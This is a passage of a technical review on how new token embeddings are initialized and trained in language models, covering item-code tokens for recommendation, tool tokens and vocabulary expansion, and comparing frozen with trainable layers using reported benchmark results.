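Grounded Token Initialization (GTI) adds a stage before the usual fine-tuning. It freezes the layers and the old embeddings and trains only the new vectors, by next-token prediction. In some prompts the model predicts an item's code from text describing the item, and in others it predicts the title, the description or both from the code. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, ties its input and output embeddings, so both kinds of prompt train the same vector, the first as an output row and the second as an input.

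The description-to-code prompts probably avoid much of the popularity problem because their input is ordinary text, and the model's layers can already tell different descriptions apart. Descriptions of a shampoo and a drill produce different hidden states, so their codes can separate by meaning from the first step.

*OneRec-Think* (2025) had already trained the embeddings of new item tokens with all other parameters frozen. This step has since become ordinary practice in industry. For models of 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (November 2026) initializes the code tokens at the mean of the vocabulary embeddings, runs an embedding-alignment stage, and then continues pre-training.

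### Results on job candidates and rented clothes

The tests compare GTI with LC-Rec, a 2024 method that starts from the mean and mixes text-and-code tasks into the fine-tuning itself. The first test used LinkedIn data, with 24,576 new tokens. The model read a job's requirements and wrote the codes of suitable candidates, and another language model judged the matches for 200 jobs. Compared with plain fine-tuning from the mean, LC-Rec raised precision at 5 (the share of the first five candidates who are good matches) by 6.4 percent, and grounding followed by the same mixed fine-tuning raised it by 21.6 percent. Grounding's advantage over LC-Rec shrank further down the list, with gains of 3.5 percent for LC-Rec and 4.3 percent for grounding at 100 candidates.

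These are relative gains, and LinkedIn didn't publish the underlying scores. A 21.6 percent gain could be a rise from 10 to 12 good matches in a hundred, or from 50 to 61.

The second test, for which scores are reported, used a public dataset of clothing rentals and 1,024 new tokens. The task was to predict one hidden rental per user. Recall at 20 is the percentage of users whose hidden item was among the model's first 20 suggestions. NDCG is also higher when the item is nearer the top.

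| Training | Recall at 5 | Recall at 20 | Recall at 100 | NDCG at 5 | NDCG at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean start, plain fine-tuning | 2.26 | 4.75 | 10.31 | 0.0150 | 0.0222 |
| Mean start, LC-Rec | 2.43 | 5.39 | 11.94 | 0.0163 | 0.0247 |
| Grounded start, plain fine-tuning | 2.30 | 5.99 | 12.22 | 0.0143 | 0.0249 |

Grounding raised recall at 20 by 26.0 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for LC-Rec. But it lowered NDCG at 5 by 5.2 percent, while LC-Rec raised it by 8.5 percent, so the paper's claim that GTI "consistently outperforms" both alternatives is too strong. The absolute differences are also small. The 26 percent gain in recall amounts to about 12 more users per thousand. Grounding may help the model find the right kind of garment but not choose the exact one.

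### How much is extra training?

The GTI paper describes grounding as lightweight, but it lists 8,000 steps training only the new embeddings, then 8,000 more with the whole model unfrozen, apparently on the same text pairs. At 128 examples per step, that is about 2 million examples in total. The plain baseline skips grounding and gets only the fine-tuning that follows, which has 1,600 steps of 512 examples, or about 820,000 examples.

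In the first 8,000 steps of the extra training, the layers are frozen, so all the learning goes into the new vectors. Any benefit from these steps comes through the starting vectors, but those vectors contain information from product texts that the plain baseline never read. The second 8,000 steps also train the layers, which could improve the recommendations regardless of the new vectors. A simple control would be to keep the trained layers, reset the new vectors to the mean, and then fine-tune, but the paper doesn't include this. The paper also gives no retrieval scores for a random start, so its similarity plots for random vectors can't be matched to retrieval results.

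The Snap experiments come closer to isolating the first half, because their text stage trained only the new embeddings. On beauty products, one pass over the data raised recall at 5 from 7.9 to 9.7 percent for the most popular fifth of items and from 1.7 to 2.0 percent for the rest. After ten passes, recall was 9.9 and 2.6 percent, so grounding can help even when it trains only the new embeddings.

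GTI may help less in larger models. It was tested only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that removing a similar alignment stage from training hurt models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters the most.

### Better starts without extra steps

When a method changes only the starting vectors, extra training can't explain an improvement. Loveland and colleagues initialize each code from its codebook entry, which is the centre of a cluster of item vectors. They subtract the average of all the entries and add the vocabulary mean. To fit the width of the language model, they drop the surplus dimensions, since the text encoder puts the most important information in the first ones.

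With plain fine-tuning, this raised recall at 5 by an average of 6.5 percent across the five datasets. The gain was 15.9 percent for beauty products and under 1 percent for games. Training also reached its best score in 27 percent fewer steps on average. Recall rose by 37 percent for items that had appeared at most once as a training target. After six passes of text training, though, the two initializations performed about equally on these items.

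A code token can also be initialized from words that describe its items. *Fine-grained Semantics Integration for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to list keywords for the items that share a code token. The token's embedding starts as the average of the keywords' embeddings, which is the subtoken mean with a description in place of a spelling. With no other change, the share of tests with the right item in the first five suggestions rose from 10.8 to 11.1 percent for industrial products and from 11.8 to 13.0 percent for office products.

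Both methods improve on the default, but for different reasons. Keywords place a code among words the layers can already process. Codebook entries come from a separate encoder, so there is no reason to expect each coordinate to mean the same as the corresponding one in the language model. They help because similar products start close together, and the layers learn during fine-tuning what that arrangement means. A good initial embedding therefore doesn't have to consist of features the model already uses, at least when the layers are free to change.

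### Does a higher effective rank improve retrieval?

The GTI paper treats the low effective rank after mean initialization as a cause of poor recommendations. In its experiments the two occur together, but grounding also changes the meaning of the vectors and the amount of training, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of rank.

Other results cast doubt on the link between effective rank and performance. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models with different settings and measured the effective rank of their output matrices. The best models often had a high rank, but some high-rank models did badly and some low-rank ones did well. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving performance. These models learned whole vocabularies from scratch, so the result may not apply to a few thousand added tokens. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found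 a strong correlation between effective rank and recall at 20 among text-embedding models, but named the number of dimensions as a likely confounder. GTI's comparison avoids that confounder because all its vectors have the same number of dimensions.

In the most direct test, Loveland and colleagues shuffled the codebook entries among the codes of each level. Reordering the rows of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so the shuffled initialization had exactly the same effective rank and spread as the proper one and lost only the match between code and product. If only rank mattered, the two initializations should have given equal results.

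| Recall at 5, plain fine-tuning | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus slight noise | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled codebook entries | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Correct codebook entries | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

The shuffled figures are calculated from the percentage drops that the paper reports. For beauty products and toys, the shuffled entries kept more than half of the gain over the default, so well-separated vectors seem to be useful even when their arrangement is meaningless. The rest of the gain depended on the correct arrangement. Meaning mattered much more for rarely seen beauty products, where recall was 2.3 percent with the correct entries, 1.6 with the default and 1.2 with the shuffled ones. The shuffled entries did worse than the default there because these products had few purchases to correct a wrong starting position. The differences for common items are small enough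 that repeated runs would help to confirm them.

After training from the shuffled start, the vectors had hardly moved (their similarity to their initial values was still at least 0.94), so the model had mostly learned to use the arbitrary vectors it was given.

Good retrieval doesn't require neighbouring codes to share a category either. When the Snap team trained the default start on product text, the ten nearest neighbours of a code shared its category at most 37 percent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Yet on beauty products, ten passes of that training gave slightly better recall than the codebook start ever reached. The low category match appears to conflict with GTI's finding that grounding preserves the codebook's structure, but it may not, because the two teams used different measures and Snap trained only from code to text.

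### Tool tokens

Developers also add tokens that stand for actions, such as calling a calculator. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave each tool one token and trained only that token's output row, with the rest of the model frozen. When the model picks the token for "square", a program shows it a few examples of that tool in use. The model then fills in the argument, say 16, and the program inserts the result, 256, into the text. The model never reads the tool token, so the token needs no input embedding.

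The starting vector matters much less for tool tokens. Since they never enter the layers, the hidden states stay fixed during training, and every tool's logit is a linear function of its row. The loss is then convex in the new rows, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Identical starting vectors would slow training somewhat but wouldn't limit the final result. This guarantee doesn't extend to item codes, because they are inputs to the model as well as outputs.

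Results from a successor method support this. In *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) initialize each tool's token to the average embedding of the words in the tool's name. For the four arithmetic tools, they also tried the embeddings of the unrelated words "one", "two", "three" and "four". LLaMA2-70B solved 46.8 percent of 568 arithmetic problems with the proper names and 45.3 percent with the unrelated words, a difference of about nine problems. For LLaMA2-13B, the difference was one problem.

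A penalty that keeps pulling each vector back towards its name during training did help. It changes the loss, so it can change where training ends up. With it, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 54.2 percent, against 47.9 percent for ToolkenGPT. But on questions that require choosing the right database query, the strongest pull tested on the 13-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 51 to 63 percent with 30 tools and lowered it from 25 to 17 percent with 234. Many of those queries probably have similar names, so the penalty would hold their vectors too close together.

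Names also reveal little about when a tool is useful. *GRAFT* (2026) initializes each tool's vector from its text description, then trains the model on pairs of subtasks and tools, because the same tool can serve different purposes in different plans. *ToolWeaver* (2026) criticizes giving each tool its own token, because a library of 47,000 tools then adds 47,000 tokens to the vocabulary, and the model learns each tool separately even when two are closely related.

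Frozen layers were often enough for small sets of tools. ToolkenGPT correctly answered 73 percent of 68 one-step questions involving 13 mathematical tools, compared with 57 percent for a method that described the tools in the prompt. In a simulated household with 58 tokens for actions and objects, 68 percent of its plans succeeded, compared with 38 percent for the best prompting method. A frozen model suits these tasks because its hidden state only has to indicate which tool is needed. Even so, when Hao and colleagues instead trained small matrices added to the layers of LLaMA-7B, accuracy on the one-step questions was 62 percent, compared with 55 percent for the tool vectors alone. Training the matrices took 40 minutes on eight A100 processors, while training the vectors took two minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

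## Selective training: embeddings alone, some layers or the whole network

Hao and colleagues got a better result when they trained the layers, but this doesn't prove that frozen layers can't use new tokens, because training the layers changes several things at once. The layers may get better at processing the new tokens. They may learn facts or grammar from the training text that they could have learned just as well with the old tokenizer. They may also adapt to shorter sequences, where words that used to be ten tokens apart are now perhaps six apart.

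To measure how much comes from the text itself, a developer can train the original model on the same text with its original tokenizer. Let $S$ be a test score, with one subscript for the tokenizer and another for whether the layers trained or only the embeddings did. The gain that depends on the new tokens is then

$$(S_{new,\,layers} - S_{new,\,embeddings}) - (S_{old,\,layers} - S_{old,\,embeddings})$$

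If training the layers adds 6 points with the new tokenizer and 5 with the old one, only 1 point depends on the new tokens. That point combines better processing of the new tokens with adaptation to shorter sequences. One way to separate the two effects would be to keep the words' original position numbers in the shortened text, so that the distances between them stay the same. None of the teams below report trying this.

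### English layers with foreign embeddings

Early experiments replaced the whole vocabulary. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) trained a version of BERT, Google's model for filling in hidden words, on English Wikipedia for 250,000 steps. They then froze its layers, gave it a vocabulary for another language, and trained only the new embeddings for another 250,000 steps on that language's Wikipedia. Finally, they trained the layers on a task in English with the English embeddings, then swapped in the other language's embeddings and tested the model in that language, though its layers had never trained on text in it.

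The layers of a comparison model were trained on both languages from the start, with the same vocabulary sizes. On sentence-pair reasoning in 15 languages, where guessing gives 33 percent accuracy, the model with frozen layers averaged 67.8 percent and the jointly trained model averaged 71.1 percent. Giving each language its own position vectors and adding some noise during task training raised the frozen model's average to 70.0 percent.

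The gap was larger for finding answers in a passage, with an F1 score of 61.1 with frozen layers and 67.0 with joint training. Adding adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones, raised the score to 66.8. The experiment doesn't show whether the adapters helped the model process the new vectors or learn the new language's grammar.

Artetxe and colleagues found that grammar transferred less well than meaning. When they put English embeddings under layers trained on Bulgarian, the model chose the correct verb form 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 percent for an English model and 50 percent for guessing. On judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 56.9 percent, compared with 59.1 for the English model. But the English model was only 9.1 points above guessing on that test, which left little room to detect a loss. On a word-similarity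 test, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so the Bulgarian layers also lost some meaning.

De Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, tried the same approach on GPT-2 small, a model that writes text. They gave it an Italian or Dutch vocabulary with random vectors, trained only the embeddings until the loss on held-out text stopped falling, and then unfroze the layers. For comparison, they trained every parameter from the start for the same total time. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

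| Training | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 44.2 | 48.9 |
| Embeddings first, then everything | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| Everything from the start | 193.2 | 219.3 |

The Italian model with frozen English layers had a much lower perplexity than the 106.8 of an Italian GPT-2 that another team had trained from scratch. The new embeddings were mostly near those of English words with the same meaning. For a sample of 200 English tokens, the nearest Italian token was a correct match in 85 percent of cases and the nearest Dutch token in 89 percent.

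Unfreezing the layers lowered perplexity by 4 percent in Italian and 19 percent in Dutch. Training the embeddings had stopped helping, so these gains probably required changes to the layers. The frozen models' mistakes suggest that the layers could process the new words but lacked some of the grammar. The Dutch model sometimes used English word order in subordinate clauses, where Dutch puts the verb at the end, and the Italian model produced "di la" instead of "della". Dutch readers found the sentences significantly more human-like after unfreezing, but the difference in Italian wasn't significant.

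A poor result with frozen layers can also mean that training didn't find good vectors. When de Vries and Nissim repeated the embedding training on the larger GPT-2 medium, perplexity was 81.2 in Italian and 185.0 in Dutch, worse than with the small model. They then used a linear map, fitted on the English tokens that the two models share, to convert the small model's embeddings to the medium model's embedding space. After a little more training of the embeddings, with the same layers frozen, perplexity fell to 42.5 in Italian and 44.7 in Dutch.

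### Expanding LFM2 in two stages

Smith and colleagues ran a much larger test on Liquid AI's LFM2, which had already trained on 35 trillion tokens. The expanded tokenizer kept 63,151 old tokens and added 61,866 new ones. They copied the old tokens' embeddings and initialized each new token's embedding to the mean of the embeddings of its old subtokens. They first trained only the new embedding rows on 600 billion tokens, with more text in the languages the old tokenizer had split badly. They then trained all parameters on 400 billion tokens from a balanced multilingual mixture.

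The language rows in the table are scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gives 25 percent.

| Test | Original model | New tokens, untrained | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics in English | 49.2 | 39.0 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| Programming | 51.8 | 34.2 | 43.9 | 60.4 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
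| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |

Training the new rows alone recovered 4.8 of the 5.8 points that the model lost on average from the change of tokenizer. In Arabic it recovered 17.2 of 18.5 points, and in Hindi and Vietnamese the model did better than with its old tokenizer. This is strong evidence that unchanged existing layers can use tens of thousands of new vectors, at least well enough to choose the right answer.

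The programming score was still 8 points below the original after the first stage. The new tokenizer encodes code in almost the same number of tokens as the old one, so poor processing of new tokens in the input seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The new output rows may have taken probability from the tokens used in code.

The second stage raised the average above the original model's, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training itself may explain the surplus. The gain therefore doesn't show that the layers had been struggling with the new tokens. The mathematics score supports this reading, since English needs only about 1 percent fewer tokens with the new tokenizer, yet the score on English mathematics problems rose by 12.4 points in the second stage, more than the scores in Hindi, Vietnamese or Indonesian did. Measuring how much of the gain came from the new tokens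 would require training the original model on the same 400 billion tokens with its old tokenizer, and the team reports no such run.

The choice of training text had a large effect once the layers could change. With a mostly English mixture in the second stage, the model scored 27.0 on the mathematics problems instead of 61.8. Its score on school mathematics fell from 71.6 to 10.4 in French, but by only 7 points in Japanese. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test barely changed (64.9 against 64.7).

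### Whether to train the old embeddings

Smith and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained all the embeddings, old and new, in the first stage with the layers still frozen. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 61.3 percent, but the programming score fell from 43.9 to 1.8, and the share of generated texts free of repetitive loops fell from 92 to 19 percent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the old embeddings already matched the frozen layers and that training them broke the match. Dobler and colleagues saw similar but milder damage in their biomedical tests.

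Other teams recommend training the old embeddings. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) retrains the whole vocabulary because adding "numpy" changes the contexts in which "num" and "py" appear. Kim, Choi and Jeong (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Vocabulary Expansion Towards Multilingual Large Language Models*, found in preliminary experiments that training all the output rows was critical for generating text.

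Tying may explain the disagreement. LFM2 ties its input and output embeddings, so changing an old token's output row also changes what the first layer reads. Kim and colleagues trained the output matrix separately and left the old input rows in place. They also needed fewer than 400 steps for each stage of training, which gave the old rows less time to drift.

### The order of training

Kim's team added 8,960 Korean tokens to the mainly English model SOLAR-10.7B and trained it in seven stages:

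1. The new input rows.
2. The new output rows.
3. The new input and output rows together.
4. All output rows, old and new.
5. All output rows and the new input rows.
6. The whole network.
7. The layers only, with both embedding matrices frozen.

Each new output row starts as a copy of the row for the token's first subtoken. In the first stage, the model therefore reads whole Korean words but in effect learns to predict the next word's first subtoken from the original vocabulary. This lets the input vectors train on a task the model could already do before the expansion, while the output rows are not yet fully trained.

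The average score on five Korean tests rose from 52 to 65 percent, and English scores stayed about the same. A smaller version based on Microsoft's Phi-2 gained only 4 points in Korean and lost 9 on English yes-or-no questions. The paper reports scores only for the finished models, so it doesn't show whether the sixth and seventh stages were necessary. It also doesn't test a model trained on the same Korean text with the original tokenizer, and training on that text may account for much of the gain.

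*TokAlign++* (2026) tests the order of training more directly, in models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters whose vocabulary it replaces. It varies how much of the run trains only the embeddings and output rows before the other layers are trained too. The best results came from switching to training everything after 50 or 60 percent of the run. Training everything from the start was worse than never training the layers at all. So training the layers helped, but only after the new vectors had improved. Without a run on the original tokenizer, it's unclear whether this helped the models read the new tokens better or taught them new knowledge.

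De Vries and Nissim's perplexities of around 200 fit this pattern. With random embeddings, early updates fit the layers to meaningless input and can erase what they learned in pretraining. The learning rate also matters. Even after the embeddings had been trained, the Dutch model's validation loss rose with a learning rate of 0.0001 but not with 0.00001. NVIDIA used the lower rate for Nemotron, initialized the new embeddings with calibrated averages of subtoken embeddings, and trained the whole network from the start without serious damage. Training the embeddings alone first therefore seems most useful when the starting vectors are poor or the learning rate is high.

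### Known words in specialist text

*AdaptiVocab* replaces 10,000 rarely used tokens in Mistral-7B with words and short phrases from a specialist field, such as the history of physics. It then trains both embedding matrices and the first and last layers on 3 to 8 million tokens of text. It also includes a control that most expansion studies lack, a model with the original tokenizer trained on text from the same field. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over three fields, and a language model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of generated text about earth sciences.

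| Model | Questions correct | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 3.15 |
| Original tokenizer, trained | 64% | 3.19 |
| New tokens, untrained | 40% | 1.90 |
| New tokens, trained | 62% | 3.16 |

The text alone raised accuracy by 6 points in the model that kept its tokenizer (second row), while the model with new tokens gained only 4. Without the second row, those 4 points would seem to come from the new tokens. The new tokens did improve efficiency, by making input texts 23 to 28 percent shorter.

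The same study compares which layers to train. Average text quality was 3.16 with the first and last layers, 3.10 with either the first two or the last two, and 2.74 with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to every layer. The first two and last two layers scored the same, although the paper suggests that the last layers matter more. Every version trained other weights along with the embeddings, so the comparison can't show whether training the embeddings alone would have been enough.

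Another way to limit the effect of new text is to start with a model already trained on it. Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that eBay had trained on a mixture of general and e-commerce text. They added 30,000 tokens, initialized each one's embedding to the mean of its subtokens' embeddings, and continued training the model on the same mixture for 10,000 steps. Average scores on e-commerce tasks fell from 60.5 to 60.1 in English and from 47.9 to 47.6 in other languages, and scores on general benchmarks changed by at most half a point.

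Training the full model was enough to keep its quality, but the team didn't test whether training the embeddings alone would have done as well. Pethkar and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests that it might do as well if the model has already learned the new token's meaning.

Training the layers may matter more for writing. When given the correct preceding text, Herold and colleagues' model favored the new way of splitting the next word over the old one about 98 percent of the time in texts of 15 words or more. Mehta and colleagues kept the layers frozen, and their model achieved only about a third of the possible savings when it wrote Hindi. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Mehta's team let the model generate freely and worked with a harder language.

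*Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* also concludes that the layers need training. It added programming terms and trained the embeddings and output rows until the loss had almost stopped falling, but the model still didn't work properly. The paper attributes this to the attention layers, which are adapted to several tokens where they now get one. But the cause could instead be how the vectors were trained, as may also be true of Linder's very similar method.

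### Languages the model hardly knows

The clearest comparison of frozen and trainable layers comes from Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*. They replaced XLM-R's vocabulary with about 33,000 tokens for a single language and trained the model on text in that language for 100,000 steps. One version trained only the embeddings. The other also trained the layers after the first 10,000 steps. For three languages, they trained a further version with the original tokenizer on the same text. These are the accuracies at labelling parts of speech, with FOCUS supplying the starting vectors:

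| Language | Original model | New tokens, embeddings trained | New tokens, everything trained | Original tokenizer, everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.4 | – |
| Hebrew | 97.5 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Estonian | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 | – |
| Basque | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.0 | – |
| Armenian | 93.4 | 92.3 | 92.3 | – |
| Telugu | 83.8 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| North Sami | 71.2 | 73.6 | 92.1 | – |
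| Erzya | 56.3 | 48.6 | 76.1 | 85.1 |

Downey and colleagues conclude that training only the embeddings is inadequate for a multilingual model. That is true on average, but nearly all the gain from also training the layers comes from North Sami and Erzya, two languages missing from XLM-R's original training data. In the other six languages, the average gain was only 0.4 points. When the embeddings started from random vectors, both versions did badly in every language, and the one with trainable layers averaged 72.4 percent.

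For Erzya, training the layers added 27.5 points with the new tokens. With the original tokenizer, training on the same text added 28.8 points over the untrained model. By the formula above, almost none of the gain from training the layers depended on the new tokens, so the layers needed to learn Erzya whichever tokenizer was used. The comparison isn't exact, because Downey's team had no version that kept the original tokenizer and trained only its embeddings.

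Caution is warranted because labelling parts of speech doesn't require the model to generate text. Each model was also trained on labelled examples before the test, which may have let even the "frozen" layers adapt to the new vectors.

The translation results from Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggest that the training text matters more than the new tokens. Llama 2 averaged about 8 out of 100 when translating from English into the ten languages they tested. After LoRA training, it averaged about 14 with the original tokenizer and 11 with new tokens that started at the subtoken mean. The new tokens led to higher scores only in German and Japanese.

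They also compared training methods and recommend training the top two and bottom two layers while the model learns to predict two tokens at a time. This worked better than ordinary next-token training of the full model, but the two setups differ in training objective as well as in which layers are trained. All their methods trained the embeddings, and none kept all the layers frozen throughout.

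Arabic is a partial exception. When Dobler and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further, the version with distilled tokens improved but the one with the original tokenizer did not. Here the gain does seem to depend on the new tokens, though some of it may come from the embeddings rather than the first and last layers.

For some languages, the original tokenizer can't serve as a control. In *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, Zheng (2026) added over 21,000 tokens for each of seven languages to multilingual BERT and continued pre-training. The average F1 score for labelling parts of speech rose from 21 to 54, even when the new vectors started at random. In Amharic, the original model scored practically zero, probably because its tokenizer can't represent the script. Training on more Amharic with that tokenizer would have taught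 the model little, so it needed new tokens to learn the language. Zheng didn't test freezing layers, so the results don't show how much of the learning took place in the layers.

### New concepts and the later layers

There is hardly any direct evidence about wholly new concepts. Lampinen and McClelland's frozen model learned words it had never seen, but only words on familiar subjects. The recommendation models that learn product codes usually train the whole network on purchase histories new to the original model, so their gains reflect both better use of the codes and new knowledge about what people buy. The theoretical limits on short prompts suggest that one vector can't store a large set of unrelated facts, but they don't establish how many facts a typical new concept needs.

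In a useful experiment, researchers would invent a concept with its own rules, such as a game or a chemical process, and describe it in text the model has never seen. One version would name the concept with a new token and the other with existing subtokens. For each version, researchers would compare training only the embeddings, the embeddings plus the early layers, and the embeddings plus the later layers. If training the later layers helped both versions equally, the obstacle would have been learning the concept rather than the new token itself.

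Even for known words, there is little evidence on whether it is better to train early layers or later ones. Among these studies, only *AdaptiVocab* compares the two directly. Training the first two layers tied with training the last two, but the result comes from 300 generated texts in one field. Kim and colleagues' seventh stage trains the layers while both embedding matrices stay fixed, but they published no scores from before that stage, so the effect of training the layers can't be isolated.
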